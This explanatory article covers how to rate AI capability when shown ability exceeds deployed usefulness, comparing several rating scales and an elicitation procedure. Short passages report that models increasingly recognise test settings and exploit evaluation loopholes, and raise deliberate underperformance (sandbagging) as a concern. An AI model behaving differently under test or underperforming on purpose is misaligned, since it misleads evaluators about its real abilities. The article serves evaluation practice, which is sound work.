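# How to measure AI capability when demonstrated ability exceeds practical deployed usefulness

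## What a capability rating says, and how an ability can be shown but not used

A capability rating is a score, level or grade that AI companies, government institutes and independent testers use to describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Capability means what the system would succeed at if given a task under stated conditions, and those conditions are part of the claim. Raters usually rely on demonstrations, which are observed successes in a test, a trial run or a public showing. A system that succeeds in a demonstration may still do little of the same work elsewhere, because nobody gives it the work or because it disappoints the people who do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them.

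Competition mathematics is an example of an ability that AI systems have shown but few people use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that leading systems reached gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. These problems are written for the contest and hardly anyone else needs them solved, so low use of AI for this task is not evidence against the score. The score also doesn't show that a system could get through an engineer's ordinary week, since the report lists recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading systems struggle with.

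Judging a model by how many places use it can also overstate its ability. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a widely deployed computer model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had done well in internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases in hospitals.

### Four quantities under one word

People use "capability" to mean any of four things. Best elicited performance is the highest performance testers find after a stated amount of elicitation, which is the work of getting a system to do as well as it can through better prompts and tools, more computing time, repeated attempts or further training. Much of this work goes into the harness (also called a scaffold), the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. Reliability is how consistently the system succeeds when given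 the same or similar tasks again. Usefulness is the gain in time, quality or cost that users get under working conditions, after checking and correcting the output. Working conditions are those of real use, including incomplete instructions, ordinary users, existing software and real consequences. Adoption is how widely people use the system, and for which tasks.

An invented example shows how far best elicited performance can exceed reliability. A company sells a system that reconciles supplier accounts, which means matching a firm's ledger against its suppliers' statements and explaining every difference. Its engineers test the system on 50 accounts. They use a carefully tuned harness, allow eight attempts at each account, and have a checking program pick the best one. The system gets 45 accounts right, so its best elicited performance is 90%. The engineers then run each account five separate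 times, with only one attempt per run. The system gets 20 accounts right all five times, so its reliability on that measure is 40%.

In a customer's office, a bookkeeper needs 60 minutes to reconcile an account by hand. With the system she spends 10 minutes collecting the files and writing the instruction, then 25 minutes checking the result. Four times in ten the result is wrong and she does the account again from scratch. Her average time is

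10 + 25 + (0.4 × 60) = 59 minutes,

a saving of one minute in sixty. Of the 200 bookkeepers who have the system on their computers, 6 use it for reconciliation in a given week, so adoption is 3%. Someone who hears that the system "can do 90% of reconciliations" and someone who hears that 3% of bookkeepers bother with it have both heard something true.

The numbers can also change independently. If the bookkeeper gets a screen that highlights every match the system made, so that checking takes 5 minutes, her average time falls to 39 minutes with the same model and the same error rate. Adoption might then rise, but it might also rise because a manager orders it.

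Mondal and Bhardwaj put usefulness, which they call utility, into a formula:

U = C(after) − C(before)

C is a list of indicators of what a user can achieve, such as the quality of her decisions or how much she retains of what she learned. "Before" can mean her state before she first used the system, which suits a question about lasting change, or her unassisted performance at the same moment, which suits a question about immediate help. The bookkeeper's 60 minutes is a baseline of the second kind. They keep U separate for each kind of user, goal and setting, because an average can hide the fact that some people end up worse off. Since C measures the person's capability rather than the system's, a system with excellent test results can have a U of zero, or below zero if people come to rely on it and lose skill.

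### What it means to have an ability that nobody uses

If the bookkeepers stopped using the system, most people would not say it had lost the ability to reconcile accounts, just as a pianist does not lose her ability to play by staying away from the piano for a week. Philosophers have long analysed ability with a conditional: a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Harding and Sharadin applied this idea to machine learning in 2024. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, summarises their account: a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries".

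A capability rating requires reliability because a single success could be luck. Suppose a tester gives the system one account, sees it balance and concludes that the system can reconcile accounts. A program that prints characters at random would also print a correct reconciliation once in an enormous number of runs. The tester therefore needs to see the system succeed across a range of accounts.

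Now suppose that the system fails across the whole range. Perhaps the prompt was vague, or the ledger arrived in a file that the harness could not open. Failure under one set of conditions leaves open that the system would succeed under another, and so the tester might settle on this rule: the system can do the task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds. The rule is too generous. If the 50 accounts and their solutions were in the model's training data, the model could score perfectly by reproducing them, and a prompt that contained the answer would have the same effect. Harding and Sharadin's remedy is the conditional:

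*A model can do task T if and only if there are conditions under which, reliably across instances of T, the model succeeds whenever aiming at T is the best explanation of its output.*

"Trying" is shorthand for that last clause and doesn't imply will or effort. A tester can check for it by changing the input. If she changes one payment in the ledger from 400 to 450, the reconciliation should change, but a copied answer won't. If she only rewords the instruction, the reconciliation should stay the same, but random guesses won't. But in some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the tester has no harmless change to make. And no test of behaviour can distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour in every case.

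A capability rating measures how well a system does when it tries, so outputs that were not attempts at the task are left out of the count. Suppose the system receives 100 accounts, declines 60 because they contain personal data, attempts 40 and gets 38 right. Its raw score is 38%, but its success rate when it tries is 38/40, or 95%. A rater who publishes the 95% should also publish the number of attempts, 40, because the declined accounts may have been harder.

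An ability can therefore go unused because nobody sets the task, because the system refuses it, or because something blocks the output before it reaches the user. On the conditional account, none of these removes the ability. AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training mostly reduces how often a model tries and has little effect on how well it does when it tries. If a filter deleted every harmful answer, the model would still have the ability, but the product that combines the model and the filter would not. Evaluators therefore have to specify what they are rating. One workable convention is to count whatever stays fixed across all the tests as part of the system, and whatever varies as part of the conditions.

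The account works less well for a model whose refusal training is so thorough that no prompt could ever make it try a task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but few people would want to say that it can do the task. Requiring that the attempt also be practically available to the model solves this problem, but evaluators must then judge what counts as available.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability more simply, without reference to trying, as a model's stable pattern of performance across groups of test items that share structured conditions. A model that reconciles accounts only when it gets one elaborate prompt has the capability by Harding and Sharadin's definition. By the pattern definition, it has one strong group of results and several weak ones. The pattern definition is more informative for a small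 firm with nobody to write elaborate prompts, while Harding and Sharadin's is more informative for someone worried about what a determined expert could get out of the model.

Neither definition covers what a person can do with the model. A bookkeeper may accomplish nothing with a capable system but do well with one that could never finish the job alone. People disagree about whether an unused ability should lower a rating, and the answer depends on what the rating is for.

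### Benchmarks and two kinds of validity

Testers mostly assess capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, used to compare systems. Keeping the tasks and scoring fixed makes comparison possible, but it also lets the test drift away from the ability people care about. A benchmark provides evidence of a capability but cannot define it, if only because most things a general-purpose model might do have no benchmark.

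A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. If every faulty account among the 50 had a longer file name, a system could find the faulty ones without reading a ledger, and the score would measure something other than reconciliation. A test has ecological validity if its tasks resemble the real tasks people care about. A test with 50 clean spreadsheets may accurately measure how well a system reconciles clean spreadsheets, but poorly predict how well it would do in an office that works from photographs of crumpled receipts.

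Mondal and Bhardwaj trace much of the gap between test scores and real use to weak construct validity. For example, testers commonly score software that writes code by whether at least one of several attempts passes a set of automatic checks. In a study the paper cites, systems that score well on this measure still produced security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of solutions. The checks established that the code ran as specified, and the mistake was to treat code that passed them as good code. The paper draws on 28 documented deployments, most of them disappointing, so it shows that the gap occurs in several fields but not how common it is.

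### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have for decades used a related distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to express that knowledge. Performance constraints can keep a system from showing what it knows. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which an unsupported object floated in the air, the babies stared longer at it, as if surprised. They had expected it to fall, and poor control of their hands had hidden this. Removing a constraint can also confirm that a competence is missing. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees failed to speak only because of their vocal tracts raised one among humans and taught him sign language.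 He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

Firestone wants the same care for machines. Image-recognition networks that labelled meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" had to choose from a fixed list of labels. Their answers had looked like proof that they see in an alien way, but when he and a colleague gave people the same restriction, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar case, in which a language model could not answer in the format required by a test of reasoning about false beliefs, although the probabilities it assigned to alternative answers showed the relevant competence. It also notes that human participants may get instructions and practice rounds where models get neither.

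A failure is therefore weak evidence about capability until someone has looked for the constraint and removed it. Successes need equally careful interpretation. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating rather than through competence and a knowledgeable student who fails because of nerves. Psychologists use this distinction between performance and competence to interpret both successes and failures, but the paper criticizes language model researchers for using it almost only to explain successes away.

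The analogy with people and animals is imperfect in three ways. First, Firestone asks whether machines process information as humans do, whereas a rater needs to know whether the accounts balance. Second, a chimpanzee's vocal tract is part of its body, but anyone with the right access can rebuild a model's harness. If engineers give the model a spreadsheet program that does all the arithmetic, they may have removed a superficial constraint or built a different system, depending on the convention for where the system ends. Third, a constraint that is superficial with respect to competence can by itself determine whether the model is useful, as when an office cannot change the file format that causes the failures.

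### Maximum and typical performance

Personnel psychology, the study of how to select and assess employees, comes closer to the practical problem. Lee Cronbach separated tests of what a person can do from tests of what they actually do, and Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the idea to job performance in 1988. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) sets out the conditions for maximum and typical performance, which are two ends of a continuum. People show maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, have instructions to make a great effort, and work for a period short enough to stay focused. They show typical performance over a long period, when they are unaware of any evaluation and have no instructions to do their very best.

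Sackett and his colleagues reasoned that maximum conditions force everyone's motivation up, so the remaining differences between people mainly reflect ability. Klehe and Latham tested this on 167 business students, who rated one another's teamwork on the same scale for an ordinary stretch of the term and for a five-day period of maximum performance. Ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance. The study is modest, with motivation scores for just 79 of the students, and five days is a long time to sustain maximum effort. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled many studies and also found ability more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance. The correlation between the two kinds of performance varied with task complexity, the type of measure and the setting.

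A benchmark run with a tuned harness seems to measure maximum performance, while a month of office records seems to measure typical performance. Employers who hire people based on a test of maximum performance can be disappointed by their daily work, so AI evaluators should likewise measure whichever kind of performance the rating is meant to describe.

This explanation applies poorly to AI systems. In people the gap comes largely from motivation, but there is no good reason to think that a reconciliation system tries less hard in routine use. The people using it put in less effort than the testers did: they write hastier prompts, supply messier files, and don't pay for eight attempts. An employee's best is also limited by how much effort she can put in, whereas elicited performance can keep rising with the tester's budget, so a "maximum" for an AI system means little unless the budget is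 reported with it.

The condition that people know they are being evaluated does have a counterpart in machines. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An employee who knows the boss is watching works harder, but a model's test results could err in either direction. Exploiting loopholes inflates a score, while a model that behaves differently under test may show less than it can do. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

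### Tests and real use in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues call the performance of current systems "jagged". As of their February 2026 report, the leading systems could answer expert-level science questions and generate code, yet struggled to count the objects in an image or to reason about physical space. Software agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Such figures change quickly enough that they need a date. Jaggedness also makes it unreliable to infer one ability from another. A person who wins medals in mathematics can nearly always count the apples in a photograph, but a rater who expects the same of an AI system will overrate it.

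By their account, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, including more than half the population in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many of these people have access to the same few models, so differences this large between countries must come largely from something other than what the models can do. A capability rating based on adoption would rate the same model differently from one country to another.

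## Choosing a scale: what existing ratings require as evidence

Published scales require different kinds of evidence, so the same system can earn a high grade on one and a low grade on another. Some scales ignore adoption, which suits a rater who wants a model to get the same grade in every country. Others require a record of actual use, which suits an engineer choosing a guidance computer for a spacecraft, who may refuse anything that has not already flown. Several scales fall between these two.

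### Levels for what a system could do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) thought this single threshold gave too little information about systems that had not yet reached it. Their paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, instead grades systems on performance, meaning how they compare with people at a task, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks they perform at that standard.

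| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
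| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system that writes English at the 50th percentile writes at least as well as half of the adults who are literate and fluent in English, which is a higher standard than writing as well as half of all adults.

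A narrow system does one clearly bounded task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and is rated at the level it reaches on most of them, even if it does much better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did mathematics, and most other things, at the Emerging level, so they rated these systems "Emerging AGI" overall. Because an overall rating hides these differences, they recommend that developers list a model's level on each task in its documentation.

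One of the paper's six principles is "potential, not deployment", which means a system earns a level by showing that it can do the required tasks at the required standard, whether or not anybody uses it. Morris and colleagues give the example of defining AGI as AI that has replaced a certain share of workers. Nobody could confirm that such AI had arrived until employers had deployed it widely, whereas tests could show earlier that a system was capable of replacing those workers. They prefer to define AGI by capability because laws, social resistance and worries about ethics or safety can keep a capable system out of use. The principle also lets testers measure dangerous abilities in a closed test environment without releasing the system.

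Another of the six principles, ecological validity, requires tests to resemble real use, though the scale doesn't require a system to actually be in use. Testers should choose realistic tasks even where these are harder to score automatically, and the tasks may have social or artistic value rather than economic value.

These two principles can give the same system different grades, as the paper's own example shows. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that generates images from written descriptions, was an Expert system because its pictures were better than most people could draw. (By their own definition, they should have compared it with skilled illustrators.) Errors such as hands with the wrong number of fingers and illegible lettering kept it from the Exceptional level. But Morris and colleagues wrote that in practice DALL-E 2 might be only Competent, because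 most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. They pointed to user studies and to online marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sold their prompts.

The difference between the 90th percentile and the 50th therefore came from who wrote the prompts. The paper lists DALL-E 2 as Expert, the grade for its best elicited performance. Yet it also concludes that benchmarks should approximate deployed rather than idealised performance. A tester who followed that advice and used ordinary people's prompts might well have rated it "Competent". Both grades were estimates, and nobody had ranked DALL-E 2 against a sample of illustrators.

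Anyone who wants to apply the scale to a narrow system has to supply that missing sample. For the account-reconciling system in the previous section, that would mean giving the same accounts to trained bookkeepers and deciding what software they may use. Morris and colleagues suggest choosing the realistic alternative, so a test of whether a self-driving car is safe enough should probably compare it with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology. By the same reasoning, the bookkeepers should have their usual spreadsheets.

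General systems are harder to grade because the paper provides no benchmark. It doesn't specify which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass, except that the share will be very high but probably not 100%. It recommends a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. Google DeepMind published a successor, a cognitive framework, in 2026.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from performance. At level 0 a person does everything without AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, at level 2 it is a consultant that takes on substantial work when a person calls on it, and at level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 the AI leads and the person gives guidance, and at level 5 the AI is a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users can choose a lower one. A driving instructor,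 for example, might want a car with no automation even after fully self-driving cars are on sale. If a hospital lets an Expert system only make suggestions, the system's autonomy level is low, but its performance level is still Expert.

### Levels that require consistency

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) released its AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine five-level scales, in June 2025. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes a system that can replicate every aspect of the corresponding human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The group used formal tests where these existed, and otherwise relied on competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement.

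To earn a level, AI must "consistently and reliably" have most aspects of the ability described at that level. The experts applied this rule to the most advanced systems of November 2024. They gave level 3 to language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They gave level 2 to social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence.

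Vision is the clearest case of an ability that systems had shown without getting credit for it. A level 3 vision system handles modest changes in lighting and in the appearance of the objects it looks for, while a level 4 system handles large changes and improves using feedback on its results. The experts found a small number of systems with limited level 4 abilities, but none performed reliably enough, so vision stayed at level 3. They treated problem solving the same way. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, met some level 3 requirements, including solving problems described in ordinary language. But they were also brittle and prone to hallucination (stating false information as fact), so problem solving stayed at level 2, a rating earned by older rule-based programs that plan logistics extremely well.

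The word "most" in the rule matters as much as "reliably". Language models were rated level 3 for language even though they reasoned poorly, hallucinated and could not keep learning from experience, because they had most of the other abilities described at that level. The OECD's chapter on method is worded more strictly. There, AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the ability up to that level, though any one system may lack some. Under a strict reading of "all", language models would have stayed at level 2. Neither chapter gives a percentage for "reliably", so raters could disagree about a system that succeeds nine times in ten.

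Adoption does not affect a system's rating, so a system with a low level can still be heavily used. Robots that handle objects got only level 2, a typical example being the factory robotic arm. The OECD points out that such robots will still affect jobs wherever employers can standardise the objects and the surroundings.

The ratings are easy to misread for two reasons. First, the experts put steps that AI had already taken at the bottom of the scales and steps still to come at the top, which partly explains why every rating came out at 2 or 3. Second, the ratings describe the state of the art in a whole field, not individual products, though a firm can use the level descriptions and the reliability rule to grade its own product.

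The 2024 ratings also predate models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which spend extra computing time on step-by-step reasoning. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a post by the team behind the indicators, deferred coverage of these models to an edition planned for early 2026. In February 2026 the team still called the indicators a beta version and listed updates among its priorities in *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice on Futurium, a European Commission website. In June 2026 the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented a new measure of how closely AI matches the requirements of different occupations, but no revised ratings. The paper behind that measure, *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), treats adoption, regulation and organisational change as separate influences on jobs. In late 2026, the 2024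 ratings are more useful as examples of how the rule works than as a description of current AI.

### Levels that require use

Engineers have long graded technologies by their progress from an idea to a working product. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* has nine steps, each with exit criteria, the documents a project must produce to complete that step.

| Level | What the developers have shown | Evidence required |
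|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | A peer-reviewed publication |
| 2 | An idea for an application | A description of its feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Components working together in a laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | Components working in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of what scaling up requires |
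| 6 | A prototype working on full-scale, realistic problems | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 7 | A prototype working in the real operational environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | The finished system passing its tests | Test results that verify predictions |
| 9 | The finished system operating successfully on a real mission | Documented results of the mission |

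A relevant environment simulates or comes close to real conditions. The boundary between relevant and operational environments is not always clear. NASA's level 6 has "operational environment" in its title but "relevant environment" in its hardware description. *Technology Readiness Levels*, an older chart of the nine steps, also uses "relevant". Some organisations have also tailored the definitions to their own products, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels*, an overview from the audit office of the US Congress. A rater who reports a readiness level should name the version used.

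On this scale, an ability shown only in a laboratory stays around level 4, however impressive it is. Level 9 requires real use, but one successful mission with documented results is enough, so a system can reach it whether it has six users or six million.

From level 3 to level 8, the exit criteria require test results to match the developers' predictions. No level's criteria include a comparison with people or a minimum success rate. Software that gets 60% of accounts right meets the requirement if the company predicted 60%. A readiness level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the developers predicted.

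A level 9 rating also applies only to a particular version of a system. The National Academies' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program*, adapting a 1995 NASA paper by John Mankins, explains that a new engine for an existing reusable rocket would start at whatever level suits it, not at level 9. AI companies often replace the model inside a product several times a year. Under this rule, each replacement would need new evidence, even if customers had been using the product for years.

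Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020) applied the nine levels to AI for the European Commission in *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) updated the work in *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*. They explain that an AI technology can have several readiness levels at once, depending on how much is expected of it. A robot vacuum cleaner that roams the floor and is designed to avoid difficult situations is much closer to market than a robot that picks things up, cleans the surfaces underneath and puts them back while people and pets walk about. A single grade for cleaning robots would be misleading because "cleaning robot" could mean either machine.

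Their solution is a chart with generality on the horizontal axis and readiness on the vertical axis. Each step to the right includes everything in the steps before it and adds harder tasks or less controlled conditions. The assessor assigns a readiness level at each step. Readiness generally falls as generality increases. A fairly flat curve is promising because widening the task reduces readiness only slightly. A steep drop between two steps marks a problem that nobody has solved well enough for real use. In 2022, narrow technologies could reach high readiness, but more general ones still could not.

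The team based the charts on scientific and industrial literature rather than its own tests, and independent specialists checked the assessments. It excluded costs, regulatory delays, social acceptance and other influences on adoption, so a technology can be at level 9 even if few people buy it. Levels can also fall. If general use exposes a flaw or a safety problem, the developers may have to withdraw the system, and assessors may then have to reconsider its level.

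### Levels tied to operating conditions

SAE International, a standards body for engineers, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and Morris and colleagues cite its levels as a precedent for their own. The SAE levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work of driving. At level 0 the person drives, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. At level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at level 2 it does both, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may stop watching the road but must take over on request. At level 4 nobody has to take over under those conditions, because the system can stop the car safely by itself. At level 5 it can drive anywhere that a competent human driver could.

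Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which can specify road types, speeds, weather and times of day. A shuttle that drives itself around a university campus at 20 kilometres an hour on dry days can be level 4. A car that steers and brakes on every motorway in the country while its driver watches is level 2, although most people would say it can do more than the shuttle. So "level 4" means little to a buyer who doesn't know the domain.

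The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it designed the system to work, and the standard includes no driving test. Evidence that the car drives well has to come from its driving record. A level 4 car is still level 4 if nobody ever uses it. If engineers once got the campus shuttle through a snowstorm but the manufacturer limits it to dry days, the level covers only dry days, and the shuttle's ability to drive in snow goes unrecorded.

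Other AI developers could state a domain in the same way. For the reconciliation system, the domain might be English-language ledgers of at most 500 lines, exported from two named accounting programs. Stating this would serve much the same purpose as one step on a readiness-and-generality chart, but SAE's levels also make clear who has to watch for mistakes.

### Definitions based on economic results

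OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition has no intermediate levels, so a system that outperformed humans at 45% of such work would fail to qualify, as would one that outperformed them at almost none of it.

Whether an unused ability counts depends on how one reads "outperform". It could mean that the systems would do better than people if employers gave them the work, in which case good enough tests might be sufficient evidence. It could also mean that they already do the work better than people. Morris and colleagues think the definition implies a need for deployment, since a system produces economic value only when somebody uses it. They also note that the definition may leave out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence.

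Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test that leaves less room for interpretation. In what he calls the "Modern Turing Test", an AI system gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1,000,000 in the real world. Every practical obstacle counts against it. If no bank will open an account for software, the system fails no matter how good its business plan is. A system could also pass by luck. One that staked the whole sum on a single fair bet that paid ten times the stake would pass one time in ten, so a rater would want to see several runs.

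Morris and colleagues like the emphasis in Suleyman's test on complex, multi-step tasks that people value. However, they consider the test narrower than OpenAI's definition and see a risk in giving an AI system profit as its only goal. On their own scale, they place OpenAI's definition at about "Exceptional AGI" and Suleyman's test at about "Competent AGI".

### One system on six scales

We can now apply all six scales to the reconciliation system from the previous section. In the engineers' test, it got 45 of 50 accounts right when given eight attempts at each, but only 20 right in all five runs when given one attempt per run. In the customer's office it gets six in ten right, and few of the 200 bookkeepers use it.

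The Levels of AGI require a human comparison. Suppose 100 trained bookkeepers reconcile the same 50 accounts with their usual software. Half get at least 43 right, and the best ten get at least 48. The system got 45 right in the engineers' test, which is above the median but below the top tenth, so it rates as Competent. In the office it would get about 30 right. If office workers with no bookkeeping training get 29, that result rates only as Emerging.

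Under the OECD's rule, success with eight attempts doesn't count, because it is weak evidence of consistency. If the experts rated reconciling a tidy ledger as level 2 on the problem-solving scale, a system that reconciled only 20 of 50 accounts correctly on every attempt would not earn level 2 from this task.

The engineers' laboratory test suggests readiness level 4. In the office, the finished product is doing real work, so it could reach level 9 for electronic ledgers, provided that the company documents the results and had defined success as six correct accounts in ten. The company is also developing a component that reads photographed receipts. The system is still at level 4 for that wider task because the component works in the laboratory but no customer has it.

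SAE's levels of driving automation apply here only by analogy. The bookkeeper checks every result, as a driver watches the road at level 2. The company designed the product to be used this way, so its level is the same in the laboratory and the office.

Moving the system from the laboratory to the office therefore lowers its grade on the Levels of AGI and raises its readiness level. Adoption affects none of the ratings. If a manager ordered all 200 bookkeepers to start using the system, every entry in the table would stay the same.

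| Scale | Rating from the engineers' test | Rating from the office | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Competent, narrow | Emerging, narrow | Scoring as well as the best tenth of bookkeepers |
| OECD problem-solving scale | Level 2 not earned | Level 2 not earned | Getting nearly every account right on every run |
| Readiness levels | 4 | 9 for electronic ledgers, 4 with photographed receipts | Successful use with photographed receipts |
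| SAE levels, by analogy | 2 | 2 | A design in which nobody has to check the results |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI | Not AGI | Outperforming people at most valuable work |
| Suleyman's test | Not passed | Not passed | Turning $100,000 into $1,000,000 |

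## Finding the best performance a system can give

The account-reconciling system reconciled 45 of 50 accounts, its best score, with a tuned harness and eight attempts per account. With a plain prompt and one attempt it would have scored lower, and another month of engineering might have raised the score further. Testers therefore need a set procedure for finding a system's best performance. The one below mostly follows guidelines by METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR called its recommendations "reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

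### The procedure

The tester begins by writing down the task, the scoring rule and the budget. The budget should cover money, running time, attempts and engineers' hours, because if only one of these is limited, effort can grow in the others. She then divides the tasks into a practice set, which the engineers may study as much as they like, and a held-out set, which they don't touch until the end. This split makes the final test smaller. If 30 of the 50 accounts go to practice, each of the 20 held-out accounts is worth five percentage points of the score.

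The next step is to improve the prompts, tools and harness, using only the practice tasks. METR's minimum is that the model can reason in writing before acting, use a command line, and manage tasks too long for its working memory. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists further techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such as having several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. This step can turn a useless system into a good one, but it takes skilled people's time, and AISI finds that current methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Sometimes the work doesn't improve results. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), gave models a harness with helper agents and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, although neither had improved accuracy over a minimal harness on an earlier benchmark. They kept both in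 case future models made better use of them.

The tester can also pay for more computing, either by letting the model work longer on each attempt or by allowing more attempts. Eight attempts cost roughly eight times as much as one, and the extra attempts help only if a person or program can pick out the right answer. A program can do much of this for a reconciled ledger by checking whether it balances, but no comparable check exists for a legal opinion. If one of eight opinions is sound and the client can't tell which, counting the set as a success overstates the system's practical usefulness.

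Then come the incidental obstacles. METR sorts failures into three kinds, and treats each differently:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, or a model that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent. The tester may repair these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
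- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The tester tries to reduce them on the practice tasks, but those that appear in the final test stand.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes elsewhere. The tester decides during practice whether to patch these or to let them count.

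Determining whether a failure is spurious requires reading the record of the run, which is slow. The repairs also raise scores. That suits METR, which worries about missing a dangerous ability and treats a lower score after reruns as a possible sign of manipulation. A firm deciding whether to buy the reconciliation system worries instead about overestimating it, so it should count every fault that remains in the product on sale, spurious or not.

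Further training, or fine-tuning, is the most intrusive step. The tester adjusts the model itself, using examples of good work or rewards for correct answers. Training can bring out abilities that prompting can't, and METR includes it because company staff, someone who steals the model, or anyone who downloads an openly released model could do the same. It requires access to the model's internals, good examples and computing power. It may also teach the model something it couldn't do before, in which case the score no longer measures the original model. An ability that appears after training on a handful of examples is more likely to have been there already than one that appears after a hundred thousand.

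Under METR's rule, the tester continues until she has dealt with all the spurious failures on the practice tasks, and with either every other major type of failure or the five most important ones, with new types still appearing. She should adopt the rule before seeing any scores. Otherwise a company that wants its product to look good will keep going longer than one that wants its model to look harmless, and both will report the result as the best they could get. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering such plans in advance. Any fixed rule may still end the work shortly before someone finds a prompt that substantially improves performance.

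Last, she scores the system on the held-out tasks. If it gets 28 of 30 practice accounts right but only 13 of the 20 held-out ones, the engineers have probably fitted the harness to the practice set, and the figure to publish is 65%. She can't reuse those 20 accounts as a held-out test, because any change the engineers make after reading them turns them into practice accounts. METR also wants the testers to explain every failed run and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to disprove what the testers have said.

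### One model, two harnesses

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to match the improvement from each technique. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. AISI still quotes a range of five to twenty times. The figures come from particular benchmarks, and two techniques may fix the same weakness, so multiplying their gains could overstate the combined effect.

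The harness made a larger difference in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so it isn't the percentage of games solved. The foundation behind the benchmark tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games it keeps private, and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) it reported 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

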